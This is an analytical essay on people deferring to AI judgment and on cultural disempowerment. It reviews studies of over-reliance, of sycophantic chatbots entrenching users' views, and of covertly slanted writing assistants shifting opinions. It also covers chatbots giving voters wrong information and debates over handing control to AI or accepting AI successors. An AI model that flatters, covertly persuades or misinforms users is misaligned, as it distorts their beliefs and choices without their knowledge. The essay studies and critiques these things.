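*Deference* means adopting an AI system's judgment instead of forming one's own. Far more people will ask a chatbot whether to apologise to their sister than will join a lobster religion or campaign for a retired chatbot. One person's deference hardly affects a culture, but if everyone expected everyone else to defer, AI systems would influence most of what people teach each other.

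Suppose a head teacher asks a chatbot how to handle a case of bullying. The advice is good, so she asks again next time. After a few years most of her colleagues do the same, and when a case goes badly, the parents ask why she didn't consult the AI. The school's insurer starts requiring a record of each consultation. Nobody wanted AI to run the school, but by the time she retires, her younger colleagues have never handled a case alone and can't easily tell good advice from bad.

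### From habit to norm

There is good evidence that people take advice from AI, and some that they lose practice at tasks it does for them. The evidence that people blame each other for deciding without AI is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. In four experiments published in 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people who used AI at work came across as lazier and less competent. But managers who often used AI did not hold AI use against job candidates. The stigma may therefore fade as more people use AI, and people who refuse to use it could eventually be stigmatized instead.

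Deference to AI judgment may become a norm sooner in medicine than in other fields. Michael Bernstein and co-authors (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed if an AI system had spotted it than if nobody had used AI. A doctor who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to follow the AI even when she disagrees with it.

Some employers already expect their staff to use AI. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that using it was now a basic requirement and would count in their performance reviews. Requiring people to use AI is much weaker than requiring them to accept its judgment. But *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, whose impression is that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goal, because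 those that embrace AI succeed.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge. Calculators and search engines had saved time without this loss. According to the paper, students using a calculator still have to work out what to calculate, but a chatbot can do that for them as well as the arithmetic.

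Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. Neither result shows that people who ask AI about their marriages get worse at judging them without it.

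### Accepting wrong advice

Measuring excessive reliance on advice requires giving people bad advice, since following good advice is sensible. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an AI assistant whose accuracy they secretly controlled. People scored 25 percentage points above the baseline when the assistant was right and 15 points below when it was wrong. They accepted wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

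These results are less damning than they sound. If the assistant is right in a share *p* of cases, it changes the average score by

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*)

points, which is a gain whenever *p* is above 37.5%. Current chatbots are right far more often than that on most of what people ask them, so people who relied on one this heavily would usually still do better than they would alone. The danger is that they would seldom notice the cases where it was wrong.

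*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from about 30 points to 76.

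Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. Those who earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right. Even when the researchers reminded them of the money before every question, participants with AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared without being requested, as AI summaries do above search results.

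The experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing when they have moved from a subject on which AI is reliable to one on which it isn't, and deference is safe only if they can notice this. The experiments don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary life, because ten cents is not much and someone who has found AI reliable on other subjects has some reason to trust it on films.

Deference is even harder for people to notice when the AI agrees with them. Myra Cheng and co-authors (2025) had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or didn't. The flattered participants became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the AI more highly and were more willing to use it again. They probably felt that they were trusting their own judgment.

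### The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such problems in real use, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. One example is a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him into ranking the economy above wildlife against his own values, or draft a public comment for him that misstates his view.

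A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for such distortion. Doctors have this potential too, because they control prescriptions and tell patients what is wrong with them. It does harm only if doctors act against what patients see as their own interests.

A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On value judgments, occasionally asking the AI's opinion counts as mild, regularly asking it to settle whether one is a good person as moderate, and trusting only its ethical guidance as severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a loose test because the scale has only four levels.

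Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, though Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort beliefs. Moderate cases are more relevant to a social norm, because a norm depends on many people routinely asking AI what to do rather than on a few who can't cope without it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three measures.

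Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought than by inventing things, which was rare. In the cases about actions, it mostly wrote complete scripts, including romantic messages with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users nearly always asked for this help, and Anthropic stresses that they gave up their judgment voluntarily.

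The study found signs that users had adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. The true figures are probably higher, since few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to other conversations. Their approval fell below average when they seemed to have acted on the AI's words or moral judgments, but it remained high when they had adopted false beliefs.

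Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which could make the problem worse. To test this, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited dependence and had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to pick the best answer to each prompt. The answers picked were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so this kind of training seems neither to cause nor to fix the problem.

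The trend is harder to interpret. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within subjects such as relationships, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. But the people giving ratings may have changed. For instance, as Claude made fewer plain mistakes, users would have complained less about broken code, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

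The study uses data from one company, so it can't show whether other chatbots do better or worse, and it has no comparison group of people who asked a friend or an astrologer instead. It also analyzes each conversation separately, so someone who asks one small question in each of fifty chats would look like a light user, although she may defer more than someone with a single long conversation. The study can't detect a social norm because a transcript doesn't show whether the user's friends or employer expected her to ask.

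### What people will let AI decide

Surveys suggest that people's willingness to rely on AI judgment depends on the subject. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, most US adults wanted AI to play some role in forecasting the weather and developing medicines, but no role in advising people about their faith or judging whether two people could fall in love. Yet at least some people consult AI on matters like these. Claude's users, for example, have asked it questions like "does he love me".

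Millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information before the November 2026 midterms, according to McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Getting information from AI is different from letting it choose a candidate, but McQue reports that some chatbots recommended candidates when asked, and that four out of five produced lists of people to vote for in a test by the broadcaster NPR.

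A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots in October, and about 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) adds that 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

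Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a separate review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found error rates of up to 48% on basic information.

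Voters can check a deadline with the election office, but there is no official answer to who deserves their vote, so researchers can't count how often chatbots get that question wrong.

### Whether deference is a loss

People have always relied on others' judgment. Few patients can check a diagnosis, and hardly anyone checks an encyclopedia's dates against the archives. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

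Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to well-aligned AI, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Davidson argues that a better-motivated, more capable AI could increase people's effective control over events, much as a good lawyer gives a client more influence over a case. Kulveit and colleagues worry that human decisions will come to be seen as inefficient. Davidson thinks that view may well be reasonable, and asks readers to imagine letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

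However, a child grows up and takes over from her parents, and other adults can step in if the parents decide badly. Adults who deferred to AI would lose these protections unless they deliberately kept them. Davidson also assumes strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, doubts that people could ever establish this, and asks when most of humanity would get to consent.

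Patients can check on their doctors by feeling whether a treatment worked, asking another doctor, or suing for negligence. Their doctor also has little influence over what they want from life. But a chatbot that advises a woman on her marriage may also have written many of the articles that shaped her idea of a good marriage. If its advice was bad, she might no longer have the standards to notice. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs and stayed pleased may be an early sign of this problem.

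A second opinion may not help much, because AI systems can make the same mistakes. If two advisers are each wrong in a share *e* of cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*e*² + *ρ* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose two doctors are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. Both will be wrong in 1% of cases. Two AI systems that are each wrong only 5% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, will both be wrong in about 4% of cases. A patient who asks one adviser would be safer with an AI, but a patient who asks two would be safer with the doctors. These numbers are invented, and real doctors also share some errors because they learned from the same textbooks.

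A little evidence suggests that AI systems share errors. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked three leading models from different companies their film questions, the models were often right, but all three failed on the hardest question. One question is very weak evidence, but the models' shared preference for AI-written text also suggests that they are not independent. The Next Web describes an app called Moot, in which five AI personas debate a user's life choices and vote on them. If all five run on the same model, their agreement is little stronger evidence than a single opinion.

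On the other hand, shared errors are easier to fix. A developer can correct a mistake for every user within days, whereas doctors took generations to give up bloodletting. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and that is harder if everyone has followed the same advice. The case for deferring to AI is therefore good for decisions about drug doses, where results appear quickly and hospitals can compare them, but much weaker for decisions about how to raise a child.

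### The November 2026 dispute

In late 2026, the leaders of AI companies publicly debated handing decisions to AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball thinks people accept this because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

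Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. On this view, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should go to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

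Rival executives opposed the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei responded the same day, saying it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while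 building similar products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's guess, not based on a survey, that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover.

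AI companies are competing for customers and public approval, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they will do. Castro notes that Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are quite similar. Mowshowitz complains that most AI companies reject handover without having a better plan, and he sees no good alternative except not building superintelligent AI.

Amodei's distinction between governing and carrying out tasks is harder to apply to a benefits office than to a car. In a benefits office, AI might begin by checking forms, then recommend who qualifies, and eventually decide every case that nobody appeals. Each of these is a task, but together they are most of what the office does. A promise to keep people in charge of governing would therefore have to specify which tasks people must keep doing themselves.

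## Whether a change that people endorse can disempower them

People might also stop wanting to keep any of those tasks. This is a puzzle for the whole argument about culture, because culture forms the preferences by which people judge their own lives. If their approval is the standard, people who welcome a change have lost nothing by it. Anyone who thinks they have lost something has to name another standard and explain why it should override what people say they want.

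In a hypothetical country, most adults live with a partner and take some part in politics. Over the next fifty years, AI systems make nearly all its films, songs and lessons. By the end, most people prefer AI companions to friends and spouses, and a large majority has voted to close parliament and the town councils and let AI systems govern instead. Nobody forced them, nobody is hungry, and nine in ten say they are happy with their lives.

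One could judge this change by whether people would have approved of it beforehand, whether they approve of it afterward, whether they would approve after informed reflection, or whether the process that changed them was fair.

### Approval by earlier and later selves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same problem for one person and one AI system. They score what the AI does over *H* steps as

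*R*(1, *θ*) + *R*(2, *θ*) + … + *R*(*H*, *θ*)

where *R*(*t*, *θ*) is how good step *t* looks to someone with outlook *θ*. If the AI can change *θ*, somebody has to choose whose outlook goes into the sum.

In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first one he sees scores −100, because the old Bob is judging it, and each later one scores +100. Judging every step by Bob's outlook at the time therefore gives a total of

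100 × (*H* − 2)

which is positive from the third step on. If only the final Bob counts, converting him pays off at once. If only the original Bob counts, it never does.

The original Bob seems the right judge here. Judging the country by its earlier selves also gives a clear answer, since most people today would be appalled. But earlier selves object to good changes too. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people, and by 2021 94% did. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that serves only the preferences a patient had on the first day. It could keep encouraging his unhealthy habits of thought when he might otherwise have begun to question them.

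People often conclude from such cases that values have improved and will keep improving. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called this a moral optical illusion, because people who measure progress by closeness to their own values will see worse values the further they look into either the past or the future. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that if there are moral facts, as there are scientific ones, later generations might know more of them. Duvenaud accepted this but doubted that AI successors would care about those facts by default. Whether or not there are moral facts, people's earlier selves would disapprove of nearly any large change in values, so their disapproval is weak evidence of a loss.

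The country passes easily if its people judge the change afterwards, but so would almost any country whose media had fifty years to shape its people. The philosopher Jon Elster discusses this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He then thinks he loses nothing by going without them, but he thinks so only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. If people's preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied with anything done to them, so their satisfaction wouldn't show what should be done.

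The fable fits the country only partly, because at first its people could have had both companions and friends. It fits better once half the neighbours stay in with their companions, because the rest then have fewer people to meet, and some may decide that they never much liked company. Similarly, people whose votes no longer make a difference may decide that politics was boring.

Carroll and colleagues also consider letting AI influence people only if all their possible selves would prefer the result to having no AI. An AI tutor that teaches a child to read would probably pass, but AI-made media in the country would not, because people's earlier selves object to it. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that doing nothing always passes this test, so following the rule would often mean doing nothing. Another option is to use the preferences people would have had without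 AI. But nobody can know what those would be after fifty years, and if Hanson is right that culture was already drifting, they may be no wiser than the preferences people form with AI.

### Approval after informed reflection

Duvenaud distinguishes between people making decisions and people getting outcomes that they would approve of on reflection. He expects a good future to leave most decisions to AI, as long as people would give it "two thumbs up" whenever it asked how it was doing. On this view, closing parliament is a loss only if the AI systems then do things that citizens would reject on reflection. Duvenaud still wants people to stay in control until they can be confident of the result, because otherwise they would get what they want only by luck.

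Forethought, a research group, has published a stronger case for handing decisions over to AI. The main claim is that the quality of decisions matters more than whether people have a democratic say in them. One worry is that AI might pursue a version of the good that people find alien. The piece's reply is that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway, and that AI decisions only have to be better than the alternative.

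Reflection is hard to use as a test because people reflect with the values they already have. A forty-year-old woman in the country's fiftieth year may never have had a close human friend. She can read about friendship, but this may not tell her what she is missing.

Kanwal and Tran make "reflective endorsement" one of several limits on what AI may do to people. They measure it by how much people would regret the outcome, given the preferences they end up with. Taken alone, this measure again relies on the approval of people's later selves, so they also want a limit on manipulation. Another limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants and lasting values. A man who values friendship but spends every evening with an AI companion has such a conflict. His grandchildren may spend their evenings the same way without any conflict, because they no longer value friendship.

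Duvenaud suggests a way to reflect better. People often say they don't care who runs the Earth in a thousand years, but he thinks they have never practised caring about it. When he imagines another race in charge by then, he asks on which day his own descendants starved or had to make way. People in the country could do something similar at the start by asking whether they would mind if their daughter stopped bringing friends home, or if nobody in town knew how to run a meeting. They would need to consider the end result as well as the steps, since people can accept a long series of small changes that they would have refused as a whole.

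### The fairness of the process

Nora Ammann, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, looks at how values change rather than at who approves of the change. Her essay series *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Freezing everyone's values as they are today would therefore also be wrong.

Ammann illustrates legitimacy with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Finley watches what a recommendation algorithm offers and is obsessed within weeks. Although all three end up with the same taste, Daniel's change seems legitimate, Elsa's does not, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Ammann thinks the main difference between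 Daniel and Elsa is that Daniel directed his change and could have stopped at any point.

The country is most like Finley, and whether its change was fair depends on the details. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists some useful ones: whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. If companies designed companions to make users drop their friends, the change was unfair. It was much fairer if people could try living without a companion, heard from others who had done so, and could reopen parliament if they changed their minds.

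Most people alive in the fiftieth year grew up during the change and never chose it. But no child chooses a culture, and Ammann acknowledges that the account still has to deal with parenting and education. For people born into a culture, a fair process probably requires that they can question it as adults and turn to another way of life.

A fair process can still end badly, since people can argue freely and reach terrible conclusions. Insisting on a fair process also means giving up some good changes. Ammann, for example, would generally rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. Even so, fairness is the best of these tests for this argument, because disempowerment is a loss of influence, and people can be satisfied with a change they had no influence over.

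### A loss that hides itself

In *Memetic Capture*, Subramanyam Sahoo argues that cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but if culture has changed what they want, they may feel no loss and so have no reason to resist. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, public consultations and elections won't be enough, and that governments need rules in place before companies release AI systems that shape culture.

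*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) describes a similar effect in individuals, which it calls "preference inversion", where people experience their dependence on AI as a preference once they can no longer manage without it. This is a prediction from a theoretical model, not an experimental finding. Kulveit's expectation that disempowerment will feel fine is also a prediction.

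The obvious objection is that nothing could refute such a claim, because both complaints and contentment would count as evidence of harm. Sahoo's definition makes this problem worse because it requires that memetic capture go unrecognised, so a country whose people noticed the change and objected would not be a counterexample.

But researchers can look beyond whether people say they are content. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, which Kanwal and Tran cite, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Most of them had presumably been using it because they wanted to, so people can choose to use something without noticing a harm that becomes visible after some time away.

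A similar trial could have people in the country live without AI companions for several months. They would have to take part in groups, because someone who gives up a companion alone may find nobody to talk to. It would count in favour of the claim that they had lost something if they felt better during the trial but went back anyway, and against it if they felt no better and were glad to go back.

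Researchers could also tell people exactly how a company had shaped their tastes. The fox might reconsider the grapes if he understood why he had stopped wanting them. Preferences that people keep after learning how they were influenced are less likely to depend on hidden influence. The self-concealment claim also implies that people who take in more AI-made culture will find it harder to explain what earlier generations valued and why. If heavy users could explain those values as well as light users, and still argued about whether the change was worth it, that would be evidence against the claim.

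Sahoo concedes that a community might choose AI-made culture in a fair vote, even if this reduced the community's own influence. Sahoo would respect the choice but keep a way to reverse it, and admits that this leaves a tension. It is unclear whether people could still reverse such a choice after fifty years.

### Successionism in its holders' terms

The most extreme change that people could endorse is their own replacement, which successionists would accept or even welcome. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the prospect less alarming than many others did because he thought of future machines as "mind children", made in humanity's likeness. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also compares AI to children, whom parents guide but don't control forever.

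Other successionists appeal to the value of minds. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page in 2015 described digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor". In this view, a life matters because of the mind that lives it, and preferring humans to a greater mind merely because they are human is a prejudice like racism. Some people also say they feel no closer to humans living ten thousand years from now than to AI systems of that time.

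Wiblin put a more modest version to Duvenaud. If AI systems have well-being and people would keep using them without caring about it, someone who thinks all well-being matters might prefer AI to take control. Duvenaud replied that competing AI systems might create AI slaves of their own, as human societies have enslaved people.

Successionism still seems to be a minority view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors, where the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

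*Why I am not a successionist* opposes replacing humanity with a successor, even a morally better one. In its thought experiment, chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The writer would rather have human descendants settle other planets, even if this took longer and produced less total well-being. However, the writer thinks a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

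### Why such a view might spread

Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) is mostly about why successionism might catch on, rather than whether it is true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to think well of themselves. Others find it sad that machines may surpass them at everything they are proud of. Beliefs that relieve such tension spread more easily, and successionism relieves a lot of it by presenting the builders as heroes and human obsolescence as progress.

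Kulveit thinks people assemble the view from ideas that are already popular, such as guilt about how humans treat animals, opposition to prejudice and faith in progress. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious may help the view spread, although AI companies have reasons to make their products deny being conscious.

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented that one could write much the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. Another commenter mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that belief in AI risk appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have a secret, momentous insight. The commenter also warned that such a broad explanation could undermine almost any belief, including true ones reached by careful reasoning.

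Kulveit replied that ethics and the far future are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that hardly any philosophers endorse these forms of successionism. This argument is better than the psychological one, but it depends on showing that the successionists' reasons are bad, which the essay addresses only in a short appendix.

The explanation does make the view's popularity less useful as evidence. By Bayes' rule, learning that a belief has spread multiplies the odds that it is true by

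P(it spreads, if true) / P(it spreads, if false)

If Kulveit is right that successionism would spread about equally well either way, this ratio is close to 1, and the spread of successionism should not change anyone's confidence in it.

Kulveit's account is also testable. It predicts the greatest tension among people closest to AI development, so researchers could survey engineers over time to see whether they become more sympathetic to successionism after joining an AI company or already favoured it. One commenter complained that people who write about the spread of ideas seldom do such work, because most of them want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong.

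The appendix argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would take force or trickery. Fifty years of AI-made culture could change that preference. Kulveit accepts that a much wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover. So if most people came to want one, Kulveit could object only by showing that they had not reflected well enough or that the process that changed their minds was unfair.

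## Detecting value change in a population and tracing it to AI

Either objection would need evidence about what had changed people's minds. Suppose that surveys in 2036 find fewer parents who want their children to learn to be unselfish. Anyone who blames AI for this has to show three things:

- Parents' values changed, not just the way they answer surveys.
- Contact with AI caused the change.
- The change goes against people's interests.

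A pollster can establish that values changed without knowing why, and an experimenter who changes people's opinions in a laboratory may not know whether anything similar is happening outside it. Researchers have made the most progress on cause, mostly through experiments that last a few minutes. Nobody seems to have shown that AI has changed the general values of a population, but few studies could have detected such a change.

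### Why simple comparisons mislead

Values were changing long before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Americans' growing approval of interracial marriage between 1958 and 2021 was a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations, or about 0.05 standard deviations a year, if attitudes follow a bell curve with a constant spread. The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. Comparing surveys from before and after 2022 would therefore mix any effect of AI with changes that were already under way.

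Comparing heavy AI users with other people has another flaw, because the two groups may have differed before they used AI. In a three-wave survey of 8,806 people in six European countries, *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) found that people who trusted political institutions more, especially the EU, had more positive attitudes to AI. If people who like AI also use it more, heavy users will be more trusting even if AI has no effect on trust.

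AI also influences people who never use it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said he was close to spending half his office time interacting with AI systems, and that their ideas were spreading through him. His listeners hear those ideas whether or not they use a chatbot. This makes non-users more like users, so comparing the two groups understates AI's effect.

Non-users are also becoming scarce. In Slovenia, 80% of adult internet users used generative AI in May 2026, up from 51% in 2025, according to the Center for Social Informatics (2026) at the University of Ljubljana. Adoption in the US looks slower. *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026) puts chatbot use there at 49%, and Gallup (2026) found that use among 14- to 29-year-olds had hardly changed in a year. But people who still avoid AI in ten years will probably be unusual in other ways,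 as people without a television were in 1990.

Researchers can't avoid these problems by studying what people write, because AI now helps to write much of it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how this help changes the way readers perceive writers and their views. If letters to a newspaper became more conciliatory, the writers' software might be the cause, rather than a change in their values.

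### Writing assistants with a slant

The best evidence about cause comes from experiments that randomly assign people to use AI or not. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue for one side. Those who got suggestions were about twice as likely to argue that side in their posts.

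Participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

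Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because stating a view first might have committed people to it. They found that the assistant had shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. People may therefore misremember their old opinions after changing their minds, so a researcher who asks people in 2036 what they valued in 2026 can't rely on the answers.

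Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others fixed this weakness in a follow-up published in March 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who wrote with a slanted assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position afterwards than those who wrote alone. In another, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or votes for felons. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change.

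Warning people about the slant, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Reading the same arguments as a plain list also had less effect than seeing them while writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a reason. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Someone who would have thought of three arguments against fracking may never think of them if arguments in favour keep appearing on the screen. The study wasn't designed to prove causation, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

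*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers moral judgements, which are closer to values than views on fracking are. The researchers asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the middle of the scale and raise those below it. Among people it pushed towards leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later.

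This result calls for caution because extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle on their own. People who rate an act 8 out of 9 today will, on average, rate it slightly lower next time. The chatbot always pushed people in the direction of that drift. Ratings of the comparison scenarios, which people discussed with a neutral chatbot, started near the middle on average, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation, but a larger experiment with the direction of persuasion chosen at random would be more convincing.

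As in the experiments on persuasion in conversation, the researchers chose which way the AI leaned. These studies therefore show that a slanted AI can shift people's views, but not that ordinary AI systems are doing so. The follow-up to Jakesch and colleagues' experiment also didn't test whether the shift lasted, or whether a year of slanted suggestions would have a larger effect than ten minutes of them.

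### AI's favourite words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast", unusually often. If people started using those words in conversation, where they can't paste from a chatbot, AI had probably influenced them. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for this change in 824,634 podcast episodes. They trained software to recognise unscripted speech and kept only the episodes it classified as unscripted. They have since extended the study to April 2026.

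Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, although the education figure could more easily be due to chance. In sports podcasts, it fell slightly.

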